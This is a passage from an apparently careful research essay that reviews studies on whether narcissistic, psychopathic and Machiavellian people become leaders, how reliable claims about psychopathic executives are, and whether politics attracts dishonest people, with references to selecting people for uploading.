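*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples, totaling 3,131 people, to test whether narcissists emerge as leaders. Most of the studies put undergraduates in exercises such as a discussion with no appointed leader, then had observers or other members rate who had led. The average correlation between narcissism and emergence was 0.12, or 0.16 after correcting for errors in measuring both. Groups choose leaders on the impressions they form, errors included, so the relevant figure is somewhere between the two. At correlations in that range, the most narcissistic 1 percent of people would make up between 2.2 and 2.7 percent of those most likely to emerge as leaders.

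The advantage may shrink as people get to know the person. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer. Only five samples covered longer acquaintance, so the drop could be due to chance, but it fits a 1998 study by Paulhus that Grijalva and colleagues describe. Groups in that study met over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after the first discussion, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

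Extraversion accounts for the whole link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists had no advantage. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, which correlates at 0.33 with emergence. If groups cared only about extraversion, narcissism would still correlate with emergence at 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found.

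As with the surveys on uploading, the unadjusted link is still the one that matters for who ends up in charge. But the result does suggest that groups want leaders who are lively and assertive, as narcissists often are, and aren't looking for arrogance.

Grijalva and colleagues examined whether narcissists lead well, using only studies of employed adults. Across 26 samples, the corrected correlation between narcissism and effectiveness as rated by others was 0.03, or practically zero. Supervisors and peers saw almost no difference, while subordinates rated narcissistic leaders slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. When leaders rated themselves, the correlation was 0.29. A selection process that relies on candidates' own accounts of their achievements would therefore favor narcissists for leadership ability that their colleagues don't see.

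The near-zero average may hide a curve. In six samples from American organizations, with 1,713 people, supervisors tended to give the best ratings to moderately narcissistic leaders. Grijalva and colleagues suggest that a little narcissism mostly means confidence, such as believing that one has a talent for influencing people, while showing off and exploiting others appear only at higher levels. The curve bent the same way in all six samples, but it was statistically significant in only two, and even in the clearest case it explained just 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Hogan Assessment Systems, which owns the narcissism scale used in these samples, supplied the data and employs one of the authors.

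### Psychopathy: boldness and coldness

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is the main study of psychopathy and leadership, and covers 92 independent samples. According to its abstract, as reprinted by Medical Brief, psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with leader emergence and a weak negative one with effectiveness. They had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style based on inspiring followers and helping them develop.

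Credé said in an Iowa State University press release (2018) that nothing suggested "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". Psychopathic tendencies could still help people rise even if most executives are not psychopaths. Even if the correlation between these tendencies and becoming a leader were only 0.07, the most psychopathic 1 percent of people would make up 1.6 percent of those most likely to become leaders. According to the same press release, people with these tendencies could reach management at a quite dramatic rate if organizations do not screen for them.

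In a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP, Landay and Harms write that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with such tendencies were less likely to be rated as effective. They attribute this difference to a double standard, in which people punish women for behavior they excuse in men. That is plausible, but men and women with similar scores may behave differently, and raters could also have been reacting to that. Landay and Harms also found signs that the most effective leaders have some psychopathic tendencies but not many. They think the benefit comes from boldness, which helps leaders make hard decisions when others are afraid.

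Psychopathy combines several traits, some much more dangerous than others. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, asked how many leadership positions they had held. That number had a correlation of 0.13 with total psychopathy score, 0.15 with fearless dominance (a confident, unafraid manner with other people), and 0.09 with self-centered impulsivity. Its correlation with coldheartedness, the trait closest to the callousness that makes a powerful person dangerous, was only 0.05.

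Even that small correlation between coldheartedness and leadership may come from boldness. Fearless dominance and coldheartedness had a correlation of 0.53 in the survey, so if only boldness helped people become leaders, coldheartedness would still correlate with leadership at 0.53 × 0.15, or about 0.08. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that coldheartedness itself may slightly hold people back. Still, choosing bold leaders will bring in some coldhearted ones. At a correlation of 0.05, the most coldhearted 1 percent of people would make up 1.4 percent of those who had held the most positions.

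Once in charge, bold managers also seem to treat people better than callous ones do. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, subordinates who saw their manager as bold reported less abuse and more concern for staff, while those who saw their manager as mean or impulsive reported the opposite. This result may partly reflect how much subordinates liked their manager, because the same people judged both the manager's character and the manager's conduct. Someone who likes the boss will probably call him both bold and considerate.

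*No Regard for Those Who Need It* avoids this problem. Supervisors answered questions about their own psychopathy, and a subordinate separately rated how self-serving they were. Supervisors who reported more psychopathic traits tended to be rated as more self-serving, with a correlation of 0.24. They had become supervisors despite these traits, but nobody knows how many similar people had failed to.

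### Machiavellians may want status more than they get it

Machiavellianism had the most consistent link with saying yes to being uploaded, so it matters whether Machiavellian people also do well in ordinary careers. The limited evidence suggests they don't. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism wanted status more, but felt they had less of it (a correlation of -0.18) and felt less accepted by others (-0.30). People who scored higher on narcissism felt they had more status (0.44). These are people's impressions of their own standing, and cynical people may underrate theirs just as narcissists overrate it.

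*Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders were less Machiavellian, more agreeable and more extraverted than other people. When the researchers accounted for overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who was a leader. As with narcissism, the unadjusted comparison is the one that matters to the people being led, and here it is reassuring.

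Part of the explanation may be that Machiavellian people are not especially good at their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those with more Machiavellianism or psychopathy consistently performed worse at work. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a newer analysis of 166 samples, in which people with more psychopathic traits did their own tasks less well and gave their colleagues and employer less voluntary help. The people in these studies were not necessarily leaders, but most organizations promote from within, and a poor record should count against a candidate.

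All this applies to people who admit to being manipulative, and the most skilled manipulators may not admit it. Researchers have also studied Machiavellian leaders less than narcissistic ones. *The Bad, The Very Bad, and the Ugly*, a review of 493 studies of harmful leadership, counted 47 on narcissism, 17 on Machiavellianism and only 5 on psychopathy.

### Errors that could hide or exaggerate the link

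Most of these correlations are small enough that ordinary measurement problems could double them or wipe them out. Self-report can exaggerate a link, as when narcissists rate their own leadership generously. It could also have inflated the link in the survey of leadership positions, because bold people may be quicker to count running a school club as one. But if people hide their dark traits, self-report will make the link look weaker than it is.

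The choice of raters also affects the measured link between personality and leadership. When one person rates both, a general liking or dislike of the leader can create a correlation where no real link exists. Using separate raters removes this error but may understate a real link. In *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders*, de Vries reports that the correlation between self-ratings and others' ratings at work is generally no higher than 0.30 for personality and 0.25 for leadership. He argues that a study which takes personality ratings from the leader and leadership ratings from subordinates therefore cannot find a correlation above about 0.25, however strong the real link is.

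If he is right, a correlation of 0.16 is not as weak as it looks, and the 0.24 between supervisors' psychopathy and their self-serving behavior is about as high as it could be. But his limit is better understood as a rule of thumb. Two people can disagree because only one of them is a poor judge, so a study that happened to use the better judge of each quality could find a correlation above the limit.

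*The Bad, The Very Bad, and the Ugly* reports criticism that the most common narcissism questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, mainly measures the healthier side of narcissism, such as confidence. If so, its link with leadership might be weak evidence about entitled or exploitative people. Grijalva and colleagues found similar correlations with leadership emergence for all three questionnaires they examined, from 0.13 to 0.16, so the choice of questionnaire probably didn't create the link, but it is less clear which side of narcissism explains it.

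Studies of sitting leaders, like studies of volunteers alone, can also miss a link because selection has made the people in them more alike. Grijalva and colleagues checked for this and found that leaders' narcissism scores had 97 percent of the usual variance, so the problem hardly affected their results on effectiveness. Leaders could still be more narcissistic than other people, because with a correlation of 0.16, even picking the top 1 percent would leave about 98 percent of the variance.

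A more basic problem is that most researchers measured character and position at the same time. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of the dark triad at work, found that most studies relied on such surveys and very few followed people over time. If managers score as more callous than their staff in one of these surveys, callous people may have become managers, or managing may have made people callous.

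### Following students into their careers

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured students' personalities before their careers began, so the power the students later held could not have affected their answers. The students, at American universities, filled in personality questionnaires for course credit between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, the researchers asked them how much power they had at work. The researchers also started with everyone in the class, so the sample could include ambitious people who had failed as well as those who had succeeded.

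Two studies measured disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. This trait covers much of what people fear in a powerful person, though it isn't identical to the dark triad. The studies measured power by combining people's influence over decisions, their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and their rank in the organization. In the first study, 457 participants rated their own power. In the second, 214 other participants did the same, and 540 of their coworkers rated them too. The coworkers' ratings largely agreed with the participants' own, and on average the participants did not exaggerate their power.

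Extraverted students had more power 14 years later, with coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, of 0.25 in the first study and 0.24 in the second. The coefficients for disagreeableness were 0.05 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. Disagreeableness didn't help in large or small organizations, or in companies that participants described as harsh and selfish. It also helped men no more than women, which casts some doubt on Landay and colleagues' finding about gender.

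The second study suggests why. Participants and their coworkers rated how often the participant behaved in four ways. The table shows how each kind of behavior correlated with power and with the personality the participant had reported as a student.

| Behavior at work | Power | Disagreeableness as a student | Extraversion as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
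| Generous, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | -0.23 | 0.21 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | -0.09 | 0.37 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | -0.11 | 0.28 |

People who intimidated others did tend to have more power, and disagreeable people were more likely to use intimidation. But generous people also tended to have more power, and disagreeable people were less generous. When Anderson and colleagues estimated both effects together, disagreeable people gained 0.11 through aggression and lost 0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts did more of every behavior associated with power.

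This explanation is less certain than the main result. The participants chose which coworkers would rate them, and those coworkers judged behavior and power at the same time, so they may have thought better of a colleague because he was powerful. Holding power may also make it easier to be generous. Still, *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* found a similar pattern. In the groups it studied, agreeable people tended to look after other members, and people who seemed trustworthy got higher ratings as leaders. Extraverts gained by focusing on the task and seeming assertive.

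### How far the null result reaches

The data from Anderson and colleagues' two studies don't quite support their conclusion that nasty people "reach the top just as often" as nice ones. Combining the studies gives a coefficient of about 0.04, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from -0.04 to 0.11. Across that range, the most disagreeable 1 percent of people would make up between 0.7 and 2 percent of the most powerful 1 percent. This rules out a large advantage, but it is compatible with the weak one that Landay and colleagues found for psychopathy.

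Few of the participants, who were about 38 on average, had reached top positions. A sample of 671 also contains only six or seven people from the most disagreeable 1 percent. All the participants had attended elite American universities, and only about a third of those contacted for the first study replied. People who replied had the same average personality as those who didn't, but disagreeable people whose careers had gone badly might still have been less willing to answer, which would make disagreeableness look more useful than it was.

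The first study also excluded anyone in an organization with fewer than five employees. That makes sense in a study of hierarchies, but it leaves out people who had just founded a company, and founders don't need coworkers' approval to be in charge. The findings may not apply to politicians either. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that they do not directly address elections, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

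Within these limits, the study is better evidence about ordinary careers than any survey of sitting leaders. Its outcome, a person's power at 38, reflects both how much they wanted power and how far other people let them have it. If callous people want status more, as *Climbing the Dark Ladder* found, but end up with no more power than anyone else, something must be holding them back. Most likely it is other people, who have plenty of time over 14 years to learn how each person treats others.

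Selection for uploading could skip that stage. If the organizers took the keenest applicants, the correlation between dark traits and wanting to lead would matter more than the correlation with success at work, which is several times smaller. If they chose by interview, they would be judging near-strangers, and narcissists do best with people who have known them for less than a week.

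## Are psychopaths common among senior executives?

Newspapers report that 4, 12 or 20 percent of business leaders are psychopaths, compared with about 1 percent of the public. The 4 percent figure comes from assessments of 203 American corporate employees, most of them below the top ranks. The 12 and 20 percent figures come from questionnaires on which many ordinary people would also count as psychopathic.

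Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, helped to popularize the idea of psychopathic executives in 2002. After he spoke to a meeting of Canadian police officers, a journalist asked him a question, and he replied that not all psychopaths are in prison and that "some are in the Boardroom". The international media picked up the remark within days. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) called it a casual response and wrote that researchers still had little more to go on than a few small studies, anecdotes and speculation.

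### Eight people out of 203

The 4 percent figure comes from their own study. Paul Babiak consulted for seven companies in the United States, which ranged in size from 150 employees to more than 40,000. The companies had picked 203 people for management development programs, which train employees who seem to have potential as leaders. Of these, 72 were vice presidents or above, including 21 chief executives, presidents and division presidents. Another 86 held lower management posts, and 45 managed nobody.

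Babiak scored all 203 on the checklist himself, based on his meetings with them, what he saw of them at work, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out two of the 20 items, on revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes, because they did not apply to this group. He scaled up the scores on the other 18 so that the maximum was still 40.

Eight people, or 3.9 percent, reached the usual threshold of 30. But four-fifths of the group scored between 0 and 3, and the average score was slightly lower than in an American community sample. So these corporate employees were generally no more psychopathic than other people, but a few had extreme scores. That looks more like a fat-tailed distribution than a bell curve shifted slightly to the right.

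With only eight cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 7.6 percent. That interval is too narrow if several of the eight worked for the same company, because the sample would then provide less information about companies in general.

The comparison with the public is even less reliable. Babiak and colleagues converted their scores to the scale of a shorter version of the checklist, which other researchers had used in the community sample. They report that 3 percent of the corporate group reached the equivalent of 30, compared with 0.2 percent of the community sample. They do not explain why the conversion lowered the corporate figure from 3.9 percent. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), a review of 15 studies, lists the community sample as 514 people, so 0.2 percent is one person. Chance probably does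 not explain the whole difference, but nobody could tell from these numbers whether psychopathy was three or thirty times as common in the corporate group.

The result also depends on how Babiak handled the two items he left out, parole violations and criminal variety. He followed the standard procedure of scaling up scores from the other 18 items, so someone needed only 27 points on those items to reach 30. If he had instead given everyone zero on the two omitted items, which is arguably the right score for a person with no criminal record, only three of the eight would have reached the threshold, lowering the share to 1.5 percent.

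Nobody else scored the group independently, although Babiak discussed some cases with Hare and another psychologist. Scores on the different items were also unusually closely correlated. This may be because psychopathic traits really do occur together, but a single assessor who has decided that someone is a psychopath may also score every item to match.

It is doubtful that the sample represents executives. More than a fifth of the people in it managed nobody, and all of them worked for clients of one consultant who had told the companies about his interest in problem employees. Companies with such employees may have been more willing to take part, or companies with something to hide may have refused. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more, and only two of the seven were vice presidents. The two whose ranks are not given could have been chief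 executives or people who managed nobody. So between two and four of the 72 most senior people scored at least 25, and the confidence intervals for those two proportions together range from 0.3 to 14 percent.

### What their colleagues thought of them

The companies also supplied performance appraisals, mostly written by a person's immediate boss, and anonymous ratings from five to ten people who worked with them. People with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They got worse ratings for teamwork (-0.71) and management style (-0.49), and worse appraisals (-0.41).

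These correlations are the main basis for the popular picture of the psychopathic executive as a charming strategist who is dreadful to work with, but they come mostly from people with very low psychopathy scores. When Babiak and colleagues compared the nine highest scorers with everyone else, the nine had better ratings for communication but worse ratings for everything else, including strategic thinking and creativity. The link between high scores and bad ratings may partly reflect overlapping evidence, since Babiak had talked to people's colleagues before he scored them.

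Poor ratings did not seem to hold back people with high psychopathy scores. Scores were unrelated to rank or to whether a company thought someone had high potential. Companies fired two people for poor performance during the study, and neither had a high score. Two high scorers were disciplined and put on probation, but they kept their jobs and took legal action against their employers. Babiak and colleagues conclude that making a good impression can outweigh a bad record.

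The same result is evidence against the stronger claim that psychopathic people rise faster than others. The correlation between score and rank in this study was 0.02, although a digest from the British Psychological Society says that high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

### Managers and Broadmoor patients

The claim that business leaders have more in common with psychopaths than people might expect comes from an earlier British study, *Disordered personalities at work* (Board and Fritzon, 2005). Board and Fritzon recruited 39 senior managers and chief executives, all men, through informal and business networks. They gave them a questionnaire with 162 true-or-false statements that provides scores for 11 personality disorders. They then compared the managers' average scores with those of 475 psychiatric patients and 1,085 current and former patients of Broadmoor, a high-security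 hospital. Of the Broadmoor patients, 317 were legally classed as having "psychopathic disorder".

According to a summary by the psychology blog Mind Hacks (2005), the managers scored higher than the patients on the histrionic, narcissistic and compulsive scales, which cover traits such as superficial charm, lack of empathy and perfectionism. They scored lower on the antisocial, borderline and paranoid scales.

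The study had no comparison group of ordinary people, so it cannot show that managers differ from the public. Teachers or nurses might also come across as more charming and more perfectionist than patients in a secure hospital. Board and Fritzon cite the view that a mild histrionic personality is much like what society encourages and rewards. The British Psychological Society's digest points out that none of the 11 scales was designed to measure psychopathy. The study compared averages, so it does not give the percentage of managers who are psychopaths.

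### How "one in five" reached the headlines

The claim that one in five business leaders is a psychopath began in September 2016 with an Australian Psychological Society press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*. The release described work by the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. They had studied 261 "corporate professionals" in supply chain management and found clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits in 21 percent. According to the release, this was comparable to the figure in prisons, while only one person in 100 in the general community is considered psychopathic.

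By September 14, the press was describing the professionals as chief executives. The Independent published *One in five CEOs are psychopaths, new study finds* (Agerholm, 2016), and HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) had much the same headline. The people in the sample worked in purchasing and supply. Sources differ on where they were from. HR Grapevine describes them as American, Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?* refers to a global survey in which 55 of the 261 had high scores, and Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organization.

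Brooks and Fritzon also wrote a review article suggesting that as many as one in five executives had the hallmarks of a psychopath. *Crime Psychology Review* published it on September 21, a week after the headlines, and retracted it in June 2017. The notice says only that the authors and their institution had requested the retraction. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that another university had complained that some sentences resembled a passage in a doctoral thesis she had examined. She said that pages from the thesis and from a draft by Brooks had become mixed up, that she had paraphrased the thesis by mistake, and that Brooks had done nothing wrong.

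By Fritzon's account, the passage described an existing theory, so the retraction does not discredit the 21 percent figure. That figure comes from a separate 2016 book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, about a new questionnaire for detecting psychopathic traits in business. In January 2018, Brooks and Fritzon were still waiting to hear whether the journal would publish a rewritten version of the review. Brooks, Fritzon and Watt later published a book chapter with nearly the same title as the review, *Overview of theories and empirical findings relevant to psychopathic personality characteristics*.

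Croom (2021) later made the claim with a smaller number. In the Fortune article *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, he wrote that 12 percent of senior leaders display a range of psychopathic traits, which he said makes psychopathy up to 12 times as common among them as in the general population. *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) also reports a significant link between psychopathy and seniority, which Babiak and colleagues did not find.

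### Why the percentages can't be compared

The 21 percent figure depends on the cut-off the researchers used. Their questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, compares each person with a reference group, and according to Sanz-García and colleagues, the cut-off was one and a half standard deviations above that group's average. On a bell curve, about 7 percent of any ordinary population scores that high, so the supply chain professionals had about three times as many high scorers as one would expect. The figure of 1 percent for the general community is the wrong comparison because it applies to the checklist, which has a stricter cut-off of 30 that only about 15 percent of male offenders reach.

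Brooks's own doctoral research gives a better comparison because it used the same questionnaire for three groups: 115 people from the community, 60 professionals and business students, and 44 offenders on probation or parole (Brooks, 2017, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*). *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy* (Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues, 2020) reports how many in each group passed the same cut-off. It also describes a study by Howe and colleagues of 55 finance workers in New York, which used a stricter cut-off of two standard deviations. The table compares these results with what a bell curve would give for an ordinary population.

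| Group | People | Share above the cut-off | Share expected in an ordinary population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain professionals | 261 | 21% | 7% |
| Community | 115 | 18% | 7% |
| Professionals and business students | 60 | 12% | 7% |
| Offenders on probation or parole | 44 | 9% | 7% |
| New York finance workers (stricter cut-off) | 55 | 7% | 2% |

The community group had nearly as many high scorers as the supply chain professionals, and about twice the share found among offenders. These groups are small, and the differences between Brooks's three groups could be due to chance. But if about one in five members of the public also passes the cut-off, the headline is not evidence that business attracts psychopaths.

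A high total on this questionnaire can also reflect different traits, because fearless dominance counts toward it. The business group in Brooks's research scored higher on fearless dominance than the other two groups, but not on coldheartedness. Some of the executives labeled psychopathic may therefore be bold people who treat others decently.

People often cite a survey to claim that chief executive is a job for psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues describe it as an online questionnaire that the psychologist Kevin Dutton gave to 5,400 people. It ranked British occupations by their levels of psychopathic traits, and chief executives were in the top ten, but so were priests, chefs and civil servants. The ranking does not show what share of any occupation is psychopathic.

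### How common is psychopathy in the general population?

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples from outside prisons and clinics, totaling 11,497 people. Overall, 4.5 percent counted as psychopaths, but the rate in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The average was 1.2 percent in studies that used the checklist or its shorter version, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.7 percent, and 5.4 percent in studies that used other instruments.

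Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers define psychopathy. In two of the student samples, for example, people counted as psychopaths if they scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 questionnaire items. On average, 8.1 percent of university students counted as psychopaths, compared with 1.9 percent of people in community samples. Students may be somewhat more callous than other people, but it is hard to believe that they are four times as likely to be psychopaths. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions, each requiring several unusual traits at once, to the same 682 people and found consistently low rates.

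The 2021 review puts the rate of psychopathy among people in organizations at 12.9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3.2 to 24.7 percent. This estimate combines only three studies: Babiak's 203 corporate employees, the 261 supply chain professionals, and 204 workers at an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees. Babiak used the checklist and the other two studies used different questionnaires, so the average mixes different measures of psychopathy.

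There is some evidence that organizations contain more psychopaths. They still had higher rates than other samples when Sanz-García and colleagues adjusted for whether a study had used the checklist. But the adjustment was based on 16 samples, only three of them from organizations, so it can do little to separate the effect of the workplace from the effect of the questionnaire.

Even the checklist's 1.2 percent is an imperfect estimate for the public, because it includes Babiak's corporate employees. Another checklist sample included only men without antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy, so that sample's rate is probably too low.

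### Could the most successful psychopaths escape detection?

Researchers who consider corporate psychopathy a serious problem have a reason to think 4 percent is too low. According to Fortune (2023), Clive Boddy argues that "successful psychopaths" control their aggressive and antisocial impulses better than criminal ones do, so they can work relatively undetected, including in senior financial jobs. The checklist and the questionnaires could both miss such people. Babiak and colleagues add that observers can mistake grandiosity for confidence and a lack of feeling for toughness.

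This is plausible, and it means the true share could be higher than any study has found. But in the study with the most detailed evidence, colleagues rated the high scorers as poor managers and teammates, and their bosses gave them bad appraisals. The companies had this information and did not act on it. Other psychopaths may fool their colleagues as well as the researchers, but nobody has any basis for saying how many.

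None of these studies took a random sample of executives. Researchers found their participants among one consultant's clients, through business contacts or in business courses. Others have studied only notorious cases. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied the checklist to six chief executives of companies such as Enron and WorldCom, chosen because of the companies' scandals. Such cases may help to explain corporate misconduct, but they don't show how common psychopathy is among executives whose companies had no scandal.

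Some of the researchers also stood to benefit if the problem was large. Brooks and his colleagues hoped that companies would adopt their screening questionnaire, and Babiak and Hare were developing one of their own. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but counts from researchers with no test to offer would be more convincing. Weak samples aren't evidence that psychopaths are rare among executives either, because they could make the estimates too low as well as too high.

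### What range is reasonable?

The checklist gives the most useful estimate, because its threshold is strict and does not shift with the reference group. Babiak's count suggests that about 2 to 8 percent of the people companies groom for leadership are psychopaths, or perhaps as few as 1 percent if the two omitted items should have counted as zero. The intervals for corporate employees and the general population overlap, so psychopaths could be much more common among the employees or only very slightly more common. If the 3.9 percent figure is right, a random group of ten such people would include at least one psychopath about a third of the time.

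That range is too wide to show how strong the selection is. Suppose the corporate group were as select as the most powerful 1 percent of people, and 1 percent of the public are psychopaths. On the bell-curve model, if 1.7 percent of the corporate group were psychopaths, the correlation between psychopathy and reaching such a position would be about 0.08. If 7.6 percent were, it would be about 0.37. The lower correlation would fit the weak links in the research on leadership, while the higher one would be much stronger than any of them.

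For chief executives and other top executives, the data are consistent with almost any rate of psychopathy from well under 1 percent to about 14 percent, even with the looser threshold of 25. The figures of 12 and 21 percent do not narrow this range, because they count people with high questionnaire scores, most of whom would probably score well below 30 on the checklist.

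## Does politics attract and promote worse people?

Executives usually rise because their superiors promote them, but politicians have to put themselves forward, and then a party and the voters have to choose them. Bad people could gain an advantage at either stage. Economists who study the first stage ask who would want public office or a government job at the pay and conditions on offer. The answer seems to vary by country. Students who want to work for the state are less honest than their classmates in some places and more honest in others.

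### Why good candidates may stay away

In the model in *Bad politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2004), the reluctance of good people to enter politics is the problem, although the paper opens with Plato's praise of reluctant rulers. Incompetent people give up less to enter politics because they earn less elsewhere. Dishonest people gain more from it because they take bribes on top of the salary. So even if voters prefer able and honest candidates, they may find that few are running.

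In a small example of the mechanism, a town has 20 council seats and 200 residents who might run, half of them able. Able residents earn 100 in private work and the others earn 60. Campaigning costs 10, win or lose. Voters judge ability correctly nine times in ten and support only candidates who seem able, so 90 able residents and 10 less able ones could win. An able resident will run only if her chance of winning, multiplied by how much more office is worth to her than her current job, is at least 10.

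1. If office is worth 150, counting both salary and prestige, all 100 of these residents run. Each has a one in five chance of gaining 50, which just covers the cost. The council is 90 percent able.
2. If office is worth 120, an able resident would gain only 20, so she needs an even chance of winning. Able residents drop out until 40 candidates remain. The 10 less able ones all stay, because they would gain 60. The council is 75 percent able.
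3. If office is worth less than 110, no able resident runs, even if she is certain to win. The council has no able members.

Better-informed voters would not prevent this collapse. Even if voters judged ability perfectly, the council would have no able members when office was worth less than 110. Above that, all its members would be able. Caselli and Morelli conclude that bad politicians win mainly because good ones don't compete.

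The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose everyone earns 100 privately and the legitimate rewards of office are worth 105. An honest person will not pay 10 to campaign for a gain of 5, but someone who expects another 30 in bribes will. Stricter monitoring would shrink the dishonest person's advantage by reducing the bribes. Higher pay would leave that advantage in place, but it would give voters someone honest to vote for. People who are both honest and able require the largest rewards to run, so when rewards are very low, voters may have to choose between honest candidates who are incompetent and capable ones who are corrupt.

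Bad government can also perpetuate itself. Part of the reward of office is prestige and the satisfaction of doing a good job, and both suffer when colleagues are corrupt or useless. Two otherwise identical countries could therefore end up with very different politicians. Incumbents also influence their successors' pay and the quality of the civil service they inherit. Caselli and Morelli construct a case in which mediocre incumbents keep these rewards low to discourage able rivals. This shows that bad government could persist this way, but not that it does in any country.

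The model assumes that a reward attracts honest and dishonest people equally. If honest people care less about money and more about public service, low pay might deter greedy people rather than honest ones. *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection* (Dal Bó and Finan, 2018) also finds that some predictions about candidates' quality reverse when the costs of running take a different form. So theory alone can't settle whether politics attracts worse people.

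### Dice games in Bangalore and Copenhagen

Because researchers can't observe whether students will take bribes in jobs they don't yet have, they have used games in which players can earn more by lying and nobody can prove that a particular player lied. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated in such a game were more likely to want a government job.

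The 669 participants were final-year university students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning half a rupee per point. An honest player would typically score about 147 points. The median student reported 164, and about a third reported totals that only one honest player in a hundred would reach.

A student whose total was one standard deviation higher was 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. If between a fifth and four-fifths of the students wanted such jobs, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.10 to 0.15 between cheating and how strongly students wanted them. Under the bell-curve model, the most dishonest 1 percent of students would then make up about 2 to 2.6 percent of those who wanted the jobs most. This effect is weak, similar in size to the link between narcissism and emerging as a leader.

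Hanna and Wang also gave each student 50 rupees to split with a charity, and doubled the charity's share. Students who kept more for themselves were more likely to want government jobs. But a second lying game, in which a lie could cost another student money, did not predict job preferences. This may be because the researchers could see who lied in that game, or because some people who will cheat an institution are unwilling to cheat a person. If so, cheating in the dice game may be a better predictor of padding expense claims than of cruelty.

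The dice task did predict one kind of real misconduct. Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had been checking with surprise visits for more than two years for a larger experiment. Nurses who reported above-median totals were absent about 7 percentage points more often than the others. The nurses' totals were unrelated to the attendance of doctors at the same health centers, so the result does not simply reflect differences between strict and lax workplaces.

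In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which usually ranks as the world's least corrupt country. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. About 40 percent of Danish members of parliament have a degree in one of these fields, so the sample probably resembles future politicians more than most student samples do.

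The Danish students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on their screens, and only then reported their guess. A correct guess paid extra. Over 40 rounds, an honest player would guess right about 6.7 times and wrong about 33 times. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have claimed about 13 more than luck would explain, and 13 out of 33 gives an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. The average rate was 42 percent. Around one student in six hardly cheated, and around one in five cheated almost every time.

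Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight types of job cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. The result held for five measures of how much students wanted public work. These measures imply correlations of about -0.10 to -0.21 between cheating and wanting such work, as strong as the Indian link but in the opposite direction. The most dishonest 1 percent of students would make up only about 0.2 to 0.5 percent of those keenest on public work.

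Barfort and colleagues think motives explain much of the pattern. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to want public jobs. Those who ranked pay as one of the two most important features of a job cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to want public jobs. Adjusting for these two measures reduced the difference in cheating by 30 percent, while school grades and attitudes to risk explained none of it.

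Only 29 percent of the invited students took part, but reweighting the sample to match everyone invited did not change the result. By the end of 2017, 155 participants had graduated and found work. The difference in cheating between those in public and private jobs was almost the same as the difference between students who had said they preferred each sector, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

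### Is it corruption, pay or the job itself?

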